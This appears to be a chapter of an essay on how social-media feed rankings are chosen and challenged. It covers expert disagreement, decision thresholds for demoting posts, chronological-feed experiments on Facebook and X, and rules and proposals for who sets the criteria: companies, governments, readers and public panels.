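The procedure is circular, but it can still expose mistakes. Early thermometer makers could check their instruments only against other thermometers and their own sense of hot and cold. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how experimenters still made progress by rejecting designs whose readings disagreed with one another. The problem of the criterion shows that no one can prove a test correct without assuming something first, and this applies to temperature as well as to accuracy scores.

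### How a layperson can choose between experts

Most readers can't check a designer's test against known cases because they don't know the subject. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone in that position can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, assessments and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

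A layperson can't judge most expert arguments directly, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. This is weak evidence, since a well-coached speaker can sound better informed than a good scientist. It is often easier to find out whether an expert has an interest in the conclusion. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies.

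Counting experts is riskier than it looks. Suppose Ana, an engineer, says that the flooded town's bridge is unsafe. The strength of her statement as evidence is

P(Ana says "unsafe" if it is unsafe) / P(Ana says "unsafe" if it is safe)

If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 4, and someone who started with even odds should now be 80 per cent sure that the bridge is unsafe. If a second engineer, Ben, agrees with her, we multiply by another ratio:

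P(Ben agrees with Ana if it is unsafe) / P(Ben agrees with Ana if it is safe)

If Ben is just as reliable and made his own inspection, this ratio is also 4, and the probability rises to 94 per cent. If he repeats whatever Ana says, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. The same is true if he repeats her statements 40 per cent of the time, whether or not they are correct. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

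A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If a hundred followers repeat Ana's claim that the bridge is unsafe, the evidence for that claim is still only 4 to 1. Three equally reliable engineers who inspected the bridge separately and found it safe provide evidence of 64 to 1. Together, the statements favour "safe" by 16 to 1, although 101 people said "unsafe".

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that his formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. We think followers can sometimes matter. If ten builders each looked into Ana's record before deciding to rely on her, their trust is evidence about Ana even if none of them went near the bridge. But a layperson would need to know how the builders chose her, which is usually impossible on a social network.

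Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't verify it now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. Similarly, everyone in the flooded town will soon see whether the bridge is standing, and can then check what the bystander, the columnist and the agency each said about it.

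Readers don't have to accept an expert's or a platform's judgement blindly, but Goldman's method works best for claims with a visible outcome. It helps much less with a claim that a tax cut caused a recovery, and no outcome will show whether a feed should have ranked health content above entertainment.

### Mill on silencing an opinion

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument against letting anyone decide which opinions deserve a hearing. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false decide the question for everyone else, and so assume they are infallible. He added that a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth, and that people forget the reasons for a true belief if nobody contradicts it.

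Mill knew that people have to act on judgements that could be wrong. He thought we can rely on an opinion that has survived open attempts to refute it, but that our confidence in it does not justify preventing further attempts.

Demotion does not literally silence anyone. The column about the council stays online, and its author can send it to anyone. If moving an item down meant assuming one's own infallibility, anyone who ordered a list would be assuming it, because something always comes last. Mill's argument does not give any author a right to appear at the top of a stranger's feed.

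It does apply to some demotions, though, because Mill cared about what hearers lose as well as what speakers lose. If a post drops from second place to sixth, many people will still see it and can dispute the platform's judgement, but hardly anyone will see it if it drops to six-hundredth. A resident who could confirm the bystander's video never comes across it, so the platform doesn't get the evidence that might have corrected it. Secrecy has a similar effect, since readers can't dispute a demotion they don't know about.

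The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen objected in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) that people can suppress an opinion without thinking themselves infallible. He was right about that, and platforms rarely claim to be certain. But a platform that acts on probabilities still has to decide what probability is high enough to act on.

### How sure a platform has to be

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that even scientists can't rely on evidence alone to decide which hypotheses to accept. No evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles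 isn't defective.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for demotion. Let *p* be the probability that a post is false, S the cost of wrongly demoting a true post, and H the cost of leaving a false one where it is. Demoting the post has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × S, and leaving it has an expected cost of *p* × H. Demotion is the cheaper choice when

*p* × H > (1 − *p*) × S

which is the same as

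*p* > S / (S + H)

| Cost of demoting a true post (S) | Demote if the probability of falsehood exceeds | A post that is 70% likely to be false |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of H | 20% | Demote |
| Equal to H | 50% | Demote |
| Three times H | 75% | Leave |
| Nine times H | 90% | Leave |

Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts that are each 70 per cent likely to be false. If it demotes them all, it will demote about 300 true ones. If it leaves them all in place, about 700 false ones will remain. Demoting them is clearly better if both mistakes are equally harmful. But if demoting a true post is nine times as harmful as leaving a false one in place, demoting the 300 true posts does as much harm as leaving 2,700 false ones, so demoting them all is worse. Two platforms can therefore agree completely on the evidence and still treat the same post differently.

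The harm from each kind of mistake also varies from post to post. If the bridge has collapsed and the platform demotes the bystander's video, somebody may drive into the river. If the video is false and the platform leaves it up, some drivers will take a needless detour. S is far larger than H here, so the platform should leave the video up even if it is probably false. If a post claims that the tap water is safe again, leaving it up when it is false would be much worse than hiding it for an hour when it is true.

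A warning label can sometimes do less harm than either demoting a post or leaving it alone. Suppose demoting a true post does three times as much harm (S) as leaving a false one alone (H). Suppose also that labelling a true post does a fifth of the harm of demoting it, and that labelling a false post leaves two-fifths of the harm it would otherwise do. If a post is 70 per cent likely to be false, the expected harm is 0.90H from demoting it, 0.70H from leaving it alone and 0.46H from labelling it.

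Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70 per cent is accepting the claim that the probability is 70 per cent. A platform can't stop at reporting a probability, because it has to decide where to rank the post. But Jeffrey's division of labour would still be useful, because if fact-checkers estimated *p* and the platform set the threshold, a critic could say which of the two had gone wrong.

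The formula has a large gap because it counts falsehood as the only source of harm. It would never demote the accurate article about the doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination, no matter how many readers drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Are all criteria equally arbitrary?

The five premises show that people choose criteria and could have chosen others, but they don't show that people choose without good reasons. So it doesn't follow that one criterion is as arbitrary as another, although some people draw that conclusion from the objection.

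A resident who wants to know whether the water is safe has a strong reason to prefer a feed ranked by checked accuracy to one ranked alphabetically by author. Reasons can also persuade people who want different things from a feed. When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, people saw less misinformation and their activity did not fall. The results gave anyone who cared only about misinformation a reason to prefer the new weight, without giving anyone who cared only about activity a reason to oppose it.

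A proxy can also fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Platforms defend engagement as a guide to what people want, but participants in the Milli audit did not prefer the political tweets that engagement-based ranking picked for them. And if all criteria were equally arbitrary, critics of engagement would have no grounds for preferring a replacement.

Some choices come close to being arbitrary in the stronger sense. There is little reason to prefer NewsGuard's cutoff of 60 to one of 61, although the difference matters to a publisher that scores 60. Reasonable people also want different things from a feed, and evidence may never lead them to agree on which property it should rank by. They can still rule out many bad choices, just as fact-checkers who disagree about half-truths can agree about outright inventions.

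### Chronological feeds on Facebook and X

Recency is a criterion too, so a platform can't avoid favouring somebody by switching to a chronological feed. Such feeds are the usual proposal for ranking without a criterion, and Australia has a plan to make them the default. But ranking by recency favours people who post constantly, and after the flood it would put the unverified video first and the boil-water notice last. A random order wouldn't be neutral either, since someone who posted a hundred times would have a hundred chances of appearing at the top.

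Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. From late September to late December, they gave a randomly chosen group of consenting users a chronological feed and left a control group on the usual one. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the control group spent 73 per cent more time each day than average monthly users in the US. The chronological group spent 37 per cent more, or about a fifth less time than the control group.

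The chronological feeds contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they also contained less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether someone cares more about reducing insults or misinformation. Switching to chronological feeds had no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

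From the start, people disagreed about what the research showed. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Meta asked the journal *Science* to add a question mark to its presentation of the findings, to imply that the matter was unsettled, and *Science* replied that its presentation was fair.

A more serious dispute concerns the control group. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. The changes were partly meant to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news after the election. Using other data from Meta, the paper estimates that the share of views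 going to untrustworthy news on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent in that period.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59.1. Without a 24 per cent fall, the algorithmic feed's share would have been about 78 (59.1 ÷ 0.76), and the gap would shrink from 41 per cent to 22. These figures are only illustrative, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods don't match exactly. But they suggest that the chronological feed could have been worse on this measure even without the emergency changes, though by much less.

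The argument has since widened to research done with platforms. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of Guess's co-authors, criticizes academics for relying on the platforms' own classifiers and categories, which makes findings hard to replicate. Browser extensions avoid some of these problems because researchers can run them without the platform's cooperation, which is rare according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025).

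*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2023 experiment in which the algorithmic feed moved some people's opinions to the right. X let users choose between its two feeds, so the researchers could pay people to stay on one of them without X's help. A browser extension also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed.

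| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

These are raw averages, so the gap for conservative posts differs slightly from the 2.9 points that the researchers estimated by comparing each person's two feeds.

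On Facebook the chronological feed brought more untrustworthy content, and on X it brought more than twice as many posts from news organizations. The effect of switching off an algorithm therefore depends on what the algorithm was doing and whom people follow. It also depends on what they saw before, because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Researchers moved some people from the chronological feed to the algorithm and left others on the chronological feed, then compared the two groups' chronological feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for the people who had been moved, though the confidence interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

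This lasting influence may explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes, since all their participants had used the algorithm before. But there are other possible explanations. Only 24 per cent of Gauthier's participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to select themselves, and such people may react differently. The effects in Gauthier's study also seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

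Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on hostility between the parties. Piccardi's team found a small effect when they kept X's ranking and moved only hostile posts. Choosing a criterion that targets hostility may therefore reduce it more than removing the algorithm would, although the two studies differed in many other ways.

None of these experiments shows what would happen if everyone switched. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials work well for outcomes that arise separately in each individual, but poorly for outcomes that arise from people influencing one another, such as a society's polarization. A participant with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who write for the algorithm. If all feeds became chronological, those people might stop adding annoying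 questions to their posts and start posting every ten minutes.

### Being able to challenge the choice

The objection better supports the conclusion that people should be able to challenge a criterion. This follows from the five premises once we add that designers make mistakes they can't find by themselves, and that the people affected deserve a chance to point them out. The dispute over the Facebook experiment illustrates the value of outside checks, since Bagchi and colleagues needed data from Meta to estimate what its emergency changes had done. Introna and Nissenbaum reached a similar conclusion in 2000, when they called on search engines to disclose their rules in terms most users could understand.

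Critics need different information to challenge each kind of choice usefully. To challenge a property, they need to know what the platform is trying to achieve, and to challenge a proxy, they need data to compare it with that aim. To challenge a threshold, they can learn a lot from the number itself. If a platform demotes posts above a probability *t* of being false, Rudner's reasoning implies that it treats S as *t* / (1 − *t*) times H. A threshold of 90 per cent means that the platform treats demoting a true post as nine times as bad as leaving a false one, and a threshold of 99 per cent means 99 times as bad. Readers who know the threshold can say whether they find that ratio reasonable.

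Publishing rules so that people can challenge decisions also helps authors tailor their posts to score well, and reviewing appeals takes time. If a platform demotes a million posts a day and authors appeal 1 per cent of those decisions, reviewers who spend five minutes on each appeal will need about 833 hours a day, or more than a hundred full-time staff. The platform would also have to check a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed, because people who appeal are not typical.

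Reviewers also use judgement, so the objection applies to them, but they can consider evidence that the first decision left out. If the columnist can show that the council ignored three warnings about the bridge, a reviewer may decide that the anger was justified and restore the column's place. This can happen only if the platform has told the columnist about the demotion.

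## Who sets the criterion: companies, governments, readers and public panels

A reviewer who reconsiders the columnist's case still applies a rule that someone else wrote. On most platforms, the company's staff wrote it. Governments now write parts of these rules, some services let readers choose their own, and a few projects have asked groups of ordinary people what the rules should be.

### Meta and its fact-checkers

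A company that runs a feed can change any part of its ranking code, usually without asking anyone. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Meta would also stop demoting posts they found false, as it had done since 2016. According to Clubic's *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, Meta launched its Community Notes in March 2025 and ended the US fact-checking programme three weeks later.

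People outside the company had few ways to object. Users can appeal the removal of a post but not a ranking weight. The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy advice doesn't. In April 2025 the Board criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effects on human rights. Other shareholders could do little either, because Zuckerberg's shares carry more than half the votes.

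Meta has also kept control of the decision in Latin America. Since 9 September 2026, volunteers in 16 countries, not including Brazil, have been able to sign up to write and rate notes. The public can't see the notes yet, and professional fact-checkers are still working as before. In a statement quoted in GeekWeek's *Nowy plan Mety wywołał oburzenie ekspertów. Użytkownicy ocenią, co jest prawdą*, Meta said that once it was confident in the product, it would consider publishing the notes and gradually ending outside fact-checking. LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organizations, has asked Meta not to replace them. The Oversight Board wants a risk report for each country before any full launch, and Clubic reports that the Board had received none.

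Meta would judge its test of Community Notes in Latin America by its own measure of success, which it has not explained. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, examines the US figures released with the announcement: more than 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes, and over 200 million people who saw a note in July. He takes the 50,000 to be published notes, or one for every 28 contributors, which may be too generous. In September 2025 Meta counted 15,000 written notes and had published 6 per cent of them, or about 900. If the new figure also counts written notes and the share hasn't changed, only about 3,000 have been published. Mündges coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, so he has a stake in the outcome, but his complaint holds under either reading because none of these numbers measures how many false posts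 got a correction, or how soon.

### Ranking as editorial judgement

American states have tried to limit this discretion. In 2021 Florida barred large platforms from demoting posts by or about political candidates, and Texas barred them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. Trade associations for technology companies sued. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed to send both cases back, because the lower courts hadn't considered the full range of services the laws might cover.

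Five justices went further and held that a company engages in expression when it compiles a feed from other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a better balance of views. Broadband Breakfast notes that the principle may also be relevant to rating services such as NewsGuard.

In a footnote to her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and ignore any independent standard for content. The better a company can show that its staff made judgements about what people should see, the stronger its constitutional protection, while a company that claims only to reflect its users' clicks may have less.

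Few large feeds fit the footnote exactly. X ranks by predicted behaviour, but its staff also decided to stop one author from filling a feed and to remove posts that break the rules. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the harder case of owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave the tool to determine what is hateful. It is unclear whether any person has then made an expressive choice. The same doubt would apply to a hostility score from a language model, though a designer who wrote out eight attitudes and set a threshold has chosen more than one who only typed the word "hateful".

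Lower courts have begun to fill the gap, sometimes ruling against the companies. In August 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech. The law protecting websites from liability for users' posts therefore didn't shield the company from a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl after its feed showed her a dangerous "challenge". In September 2025 another appeals court declined to block most of a California law restricting personalized feeds for minors, reasoning that whether such a feed is expressive depends on the facts about that feed.

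### Rules in China, the EU, Australia and Washington

Other governments have more room to act, and they have used it in very different ways.

| Rules | The text's own criterion | Who applies it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, provisions on recommendation algorithms | "mainstream value orientations" | Internet regulator | In force since March 2022 |
| EU, Digital Services Act | None for content; companies disclose "main parameters" | European Commission and national regulators | In force for the largest platforms since August 2023 |
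| Australia, Digital Duty of Care | "a safe online environment" | eSafety Commissioner and courts | Passed November 2026, effective after 12 months |
| US, order on AI bought by federal agencies | "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" | Agencies that buy the models | Signed July 2025, guidance issued that December |

China's government comes closest to choosing the content itself. Under the 2022 provisions, companies must promote "positive energy" and display material that fits mainstream values in prominent places, such as front pages and lists of trending searches. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the regulator. Users can complain to the company, but they have no practical way to dispute what counts as mainstream.

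The same provisions gave Chinese users the right to switch off personalized recommendations, well over a year before the largest platforms in Europe had to offer anything similar. An off switch lets users decide whether software uses their data, but it doesn't determine who chooses what they see instead.

The European Union lets companies choose the criterion but requires them to describe it. Platforms must publish the main parameters of their recommender systems and the reasons for their relative importance. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their systems pose, including to elections and fundamental rights, and offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to ExtraDienst's *Australien will Algorithmen stärker regulieren*.

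These duties have gaps. A company can list its parameters without giving their numerical weights, as X did when it published its code in January 2026. The Act also requires platforms to notify an author whose post they demote for breaking their rules, and lets the author take the dispute to an outside body. The angry columnist would have to be notified if the platform demoted the column for breaking a rule against hostility, but not if a hostility term in the ranking formula lowered the column's score.

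Enforcement has been slow. The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The decision did not concern how X ranks posts. A month later the Commission extended its investigation to X's recommender system.

Companies have also complied only reluctantly with rules that require them to let users turn off the profiled feed. Regulators complained that platforms made the off switch too hard to use, according to The Straits Times' *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules*. In October 2025 a Dutch court found that Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one, and ordered Meta to respect their choice. Meta said it would appeal.

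Australia's Parliament tried to avoid this problem with the Digital Duty of Care law, which it passed on 25 November 2026 by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate. In September, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells had explained in *My feed, My Way* that platforms would have to notify every new and existing user with a pop-up and ask whether their default feed should include recommended posts or show only accounts they follow.

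The law doesn't make a chronological feed the default, though some reports of the plan suggested it would. Rintoul writes in *Social media laws* that the minister, Anika Wells, ruled out making recommendations opt-in. The government's description also doesn't require posts from followed accounts to appear in chronological order, so a platform could apparently still put the most engaging ones first.

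Ministers and officials decide much of the detail. Under the September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the minister specifies which services must provide which "user empowerment tools", and companies must assess the risks of their services at least once a year. Parliament later amended the bill to let people sue platforms directly, as Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* reports. The maximum fine, previously A$109 million, is now that amount or 5 per cent of global turnover, whichever is higher.

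Critics disagree about whether the law covers too much or too little. Angus Taylor, the leader of the opposition, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, according to WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law*. An analysis of the draft from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) expressed doubt that "safe" would extend in practice to risks to democracy, media freedom or free expression, which the EU's law covers explicitly. Both complaints concern the vague word "safe", and they can both be right, because a regulator could read it broadly for posts that offend people and narrowly for risks to elections.

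The US government has set its criteria through purchasing instead of regulation. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Its first principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Its second requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour ideological dogmas. The order's only example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Giving only this example, from one side of American politics, is itself a political choice, though supporters can reply that it reflects a real fault, since Google's image generator had produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers in 2024.

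The order lets a developer build a partisan judgement into a model if the user asks for it or can readily see it, and a company can show compliance by publishing documents such as the model's standing instructions. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. A company that objects can decline to sell to the government, and private customers can buy whatever they like. But maintaining a separate model for one customer is expensive, so terms written for federal agencies may also affect what everyone else gets.

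### The inquiry into NewsGuard

Officials can also pressure the companies that set criteria without writing a rule. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sent NewsGuard a 21-page demand for records going back to its founding in 2018. Broadband Breakfast reports that NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages and spent seven months negotiating. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, accusing the agency of punishing it for its opinions about news sources. The FTC accused NewsGuard of trying to suppress conservative speech and called NewsGuard's claims "untethered from both law and fact", according to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026). Newsmax, which has a NewsGuard score of 20, had repeatedly urged politicians and regulators to act against NewsGuard, the rating company said in its lawsuit.

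The FTC withdrew its demand on 17 April 2026, but the case continued, partly because of a second dispute. When the FTC approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, it set conditions on how the merged company may steer clients' advertising. NewsGuard contends that these conditions keep one of its main customer groups from using its ratings.

The FTC told the appeals court in Washington that neither the withdrawn demand nor the merger terms had caused irreparable harm (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). At the hearing on 6 October, the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about whether they had caused such harm (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The press has reported no ruling since.

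The FTC has a legitimate interest in advertising markets. If competing advertising agencies secretly agreed to boycott certain publishers, that could break competition law whatever the publishers' politics. But the FTC did not publicly specify the legal basis of its inquiry. A federal court found "retaliatory animus" in a similar case over a demand to the liberal group Media Matters. In 2024, the Supreme Court also held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that officials may not use regulatory power to coerce third parties into suppressing speech the officials dislike.

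NewsGuard could afford to fight, but a smaller rating company facing the same demand might decide it was cheaper to raise a few scores, and readers would not be able to tell.

### Letting readers choose the ranking

If companies and governments both judge content poorly, readers could choose who judges it for them. In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed *middleware*, meaning ranking and filtering services that independent organizations would run on top of a large platform. A reader could choose a newspaper, a church, a university or a fact-checker to rank their feed. The platform would keep the accounts and posts, so the reader could switch services at any time without losing contact with friends.

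Bluesky has worked roughly like this since 2023. Its posts are public, so anyone can run a server that reads them all and ranks them by any rule. When a reader opens a custom feed, Bluesky's app requests a list from that server, which returns the identifiers of the chosen posts in order. Bluesky then fetches and displays the posts. The feed's operator doesn't need Bluesky's permission or a copy of its ranking code. After the flood, the town's library could run a feed that put official notices first, and the columnist's admirers could run another that left them out.

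Bluesky's users have built more than 50,000 feeds, but that number is weak evidence of how many people use one regularly. Bluesky still chooses what new users see first. Someone other than the company has to pay for middleware's servers and keep out spam, and an operator who accepts money from advertisers may soon care about clicks.

On most platforms, middleware would need the company's cooperation, and companies have reasons to refuse, including privacy and revenue. A service that ranks a reader's Facebook feed, for example, would have to see posts that friends meant only for that reader. In 2024 the researcher Ethan Zuckerman asked a US court to confirm that he could release a browser tool for unfollowing everyone on Facebook at once without Meta suing him. The judge dismissed the case that November because he hadn't built the tool yet, which left the question undecided.

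Meta has instead added controls of its own. In December 2025, Instagram began showing US users a list of the topics it had inferred they liked in Reels, its short-video feed, and letting them add or remove some. In February 2026, Threads introduced "Dear Algo", which lets people ask in a public post to see more or less of something for three days. Both controls change the subjects in a feed, but Meta still decides how to score posts on each subject. Neither lets users give accuracy more weight than predicted clicks.

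Meta published no usage figures with either announcement. The best independent evidence about such buttons comes from an older study of YouTube, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), in which the Mozilla Foundation analysed data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed its browser extension. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43 per cent of the unwanted recommendations that researchers would otherwise have expected. "Dislike" prevented 12 per cent and "not interested" 11 per cent. Users who kept seeing the same kind of video after pressing a button had little reason to press it again. YouTube disputed the study's method and has since changed its system.

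### Defaults

The case for letting readers choose rests on autonomy. Readers know what they want from a feed better than a regulator does, and they can undo a bad choice. This argument is somewhat weaker if most people never choose. Suppose 15 of every 100 people firmly want recommendations, 15 firmly want only the accounts they follow, and the other 70 keep whatever the app starts with. Then 85 people get recommendations if those are the default, but only 15 do if followed accounts are. Whoever sets the default decides for 70 people, even though all 100 were free to choose.

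Australia's pop-up makes the 70 choose something. The Indian Express' *Australia may let users switch off algorithmic feeds* places it between opt-in and opt-out. Requiring a choice could matter. When Apple began making iPhone apps ask for permission to track people in 2021, about three-quarters refused, by industry estimates, though few had looked for the setting before. But Apple's question contained the word "track". If a platform can instead ask whether people want a feed "made for you" or a "basic" one, most of the undecided will probably choose the first.

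Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* calls for going further by making the safer setting the default and limiting what platforms may optimize for, since someone who opts out of recommendations can't opt out of being profiled. The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* reports that most experts would have preferred an opt-in rule but thought it would have provoked a fierce backlash from the companies.

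It is hard to know which setting is safer. Vasileios Stavropoulos, who studies digital behaviour at RMIT University, calls a feed of followed accounts "a different feed, not a neutral one" in Orange City Life's *'Opt-out is not consent'*. He would require platforms to state plainly what each feed selects for and to let independent researchers check what changes when people switch. His caution fits the evidence from Facebook, where the chronological feed had fewer insults but more untrustworthy sources.

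The alternatives offered to people who opt out also differ. TikTok shows European users who turn off personalization videos that are popular locally and around the world. In the flooded town, that feed would favour the furious column. The Australian kind would show the boil-water notice only to residents who already followed the water authority, which few people do before a flood.

### Effects on people who didn't choose

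A reader's choice can also affect other people. If the owner of a café in the flooded town picks a feed that never shows official notices, she may miss a warning and serve unsafe tap water to customers who had no say in her choice of feed. Someone who chooses a feed full of alarming vaccine stories and then goes unvaccinated can infect people who chose a different feed.

This argument needs limits, because almost anything a person reads may eventually affect someone else. A government that could override readers' choices for that reason alone could override nearly all of them. The argument is much stronger for the boil-water notice, where the danger is immediate and a water test can show who is right, than for political opinion. A reasonable compromise would let readers choose the ranking but place a short, published list of emergency messages above every feed, although officials would be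 tempted to lengthen the list.

### Citizens' assemblies

A public panel could write that list. In a citizens' assembly, organizers invite people at random, then draw from those who accept a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the question for several days, and vote on recommendations. In *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), the researcher Aviv Ovadya proposed that platforms hand their most contested policies to such assemblies, so that neither a chief executive nor a government would have to decide them.

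Canada's first assembly on "democratic expression" brought together 42 residents in 2020 to consider how to regulate online platforms. In Germany, a panel of 120 people organized by the Bertelsmann Foundation gave the interior minister recommendations for countering disinformation in September 2024, after hundreds of thousands of others had taken part online. Meta and Stanford University held a forum on bullying in virtual-reality spaces in December 2022, with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries.

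None of these groups could force anyone to act on its conclusions. Canada's government did introduce a bill on online harms in 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Meta chose the subject of its forum and was free to ignore the answers. It didn't hold a comparable forum before dropping its American fact-checkers, a far more controversial decision.

A panel's size affects which views it includes. If 5 per cent of the population holds a view, a randomly drawn group of 42 has a 12 per cent chance (0.95⁴²) of containing nobody who holds it. For a group of 120, the chance is 0.2 per cent. Self-selection is a larger problem. Usually only a small share of the people invited agree to come, and those who give up several weekends to discuss platform rules probably care more about politics, and trust institutions more, than those who decline. Organizers can correct for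 age and education, but they can't easily correct for these differences.

An assembly is also better suited to setting general rules than to judging individual cases. Forty-two people can decide over a few weekends that drinking-water warnings should outrank entertainment, or that demoting a true post is three times as bad as leaving a false one up, but they can't reconvene at short notice to decide whether an engineer's private account counts as official.

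### Tournesol

Tournesol, a Swiss non-profit project founded by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang and other researchers, asks the public to judge individual YouTube videos. Volunteers compare two videos and say which one more people should see, and how strongly they feel about it. They can also compare the videos on nine further criteria, such as reliability, importance and clarity.

Comparisons avoid a problem that affects ratings, which is that one person's 6 out of 10 is another person's 8. To turn them into scores, Tournesol uses a generalized form of the Bradley–Terry model. In the basic version, the chance that a volunteer prefers video A to video B depends only on the difference between their scores:

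P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent and a lead of 2 to 88 per cent. The software finds the scores that best fit all of a volunteer's comparisons, so it can rank two videos the volunteer never compared directly, provided a chain of other comparisons connects them.

It then combines the volunteers' scores in a way that limits each volunteer's influence. In simplified form, each person can pull a video's score away from zero by at most a fixed amount, say 1 point, and only as far as that person's own score. If five fans each give a video 100, its public score is 5, whereas a plain average would be 100. If two hundred people each give it 30, its score is 30, and adding the five fans doesn't change it. The drawback is that an excellent video that only five people have seen also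 gets 5.

The number of fake accounts matters under any such rule, so Tournesol gives more voting power to people who have an email address from a trusted institution or whom other trusted members vouch for. Its founders chose the institutions and the ten criteria volunteers use to compare videos. The volunteers are self-selected. Most speak French, and many came through Hoang's YouTube channel about science and mathematics, so a high score shows mainly what people with those interests think others should watch. Tournesol publishes its code and data, so critics can recalculate the scores with different voting powers and see which videos rise or fall in the ranking. It does not control YouTube's own ranking, and its recommendations reach only people who visit its website or install its browser extension, which adds a row of the volunteers' choices to YouTube's home page.

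## The same difficulty in choosing objectives for other automated selection

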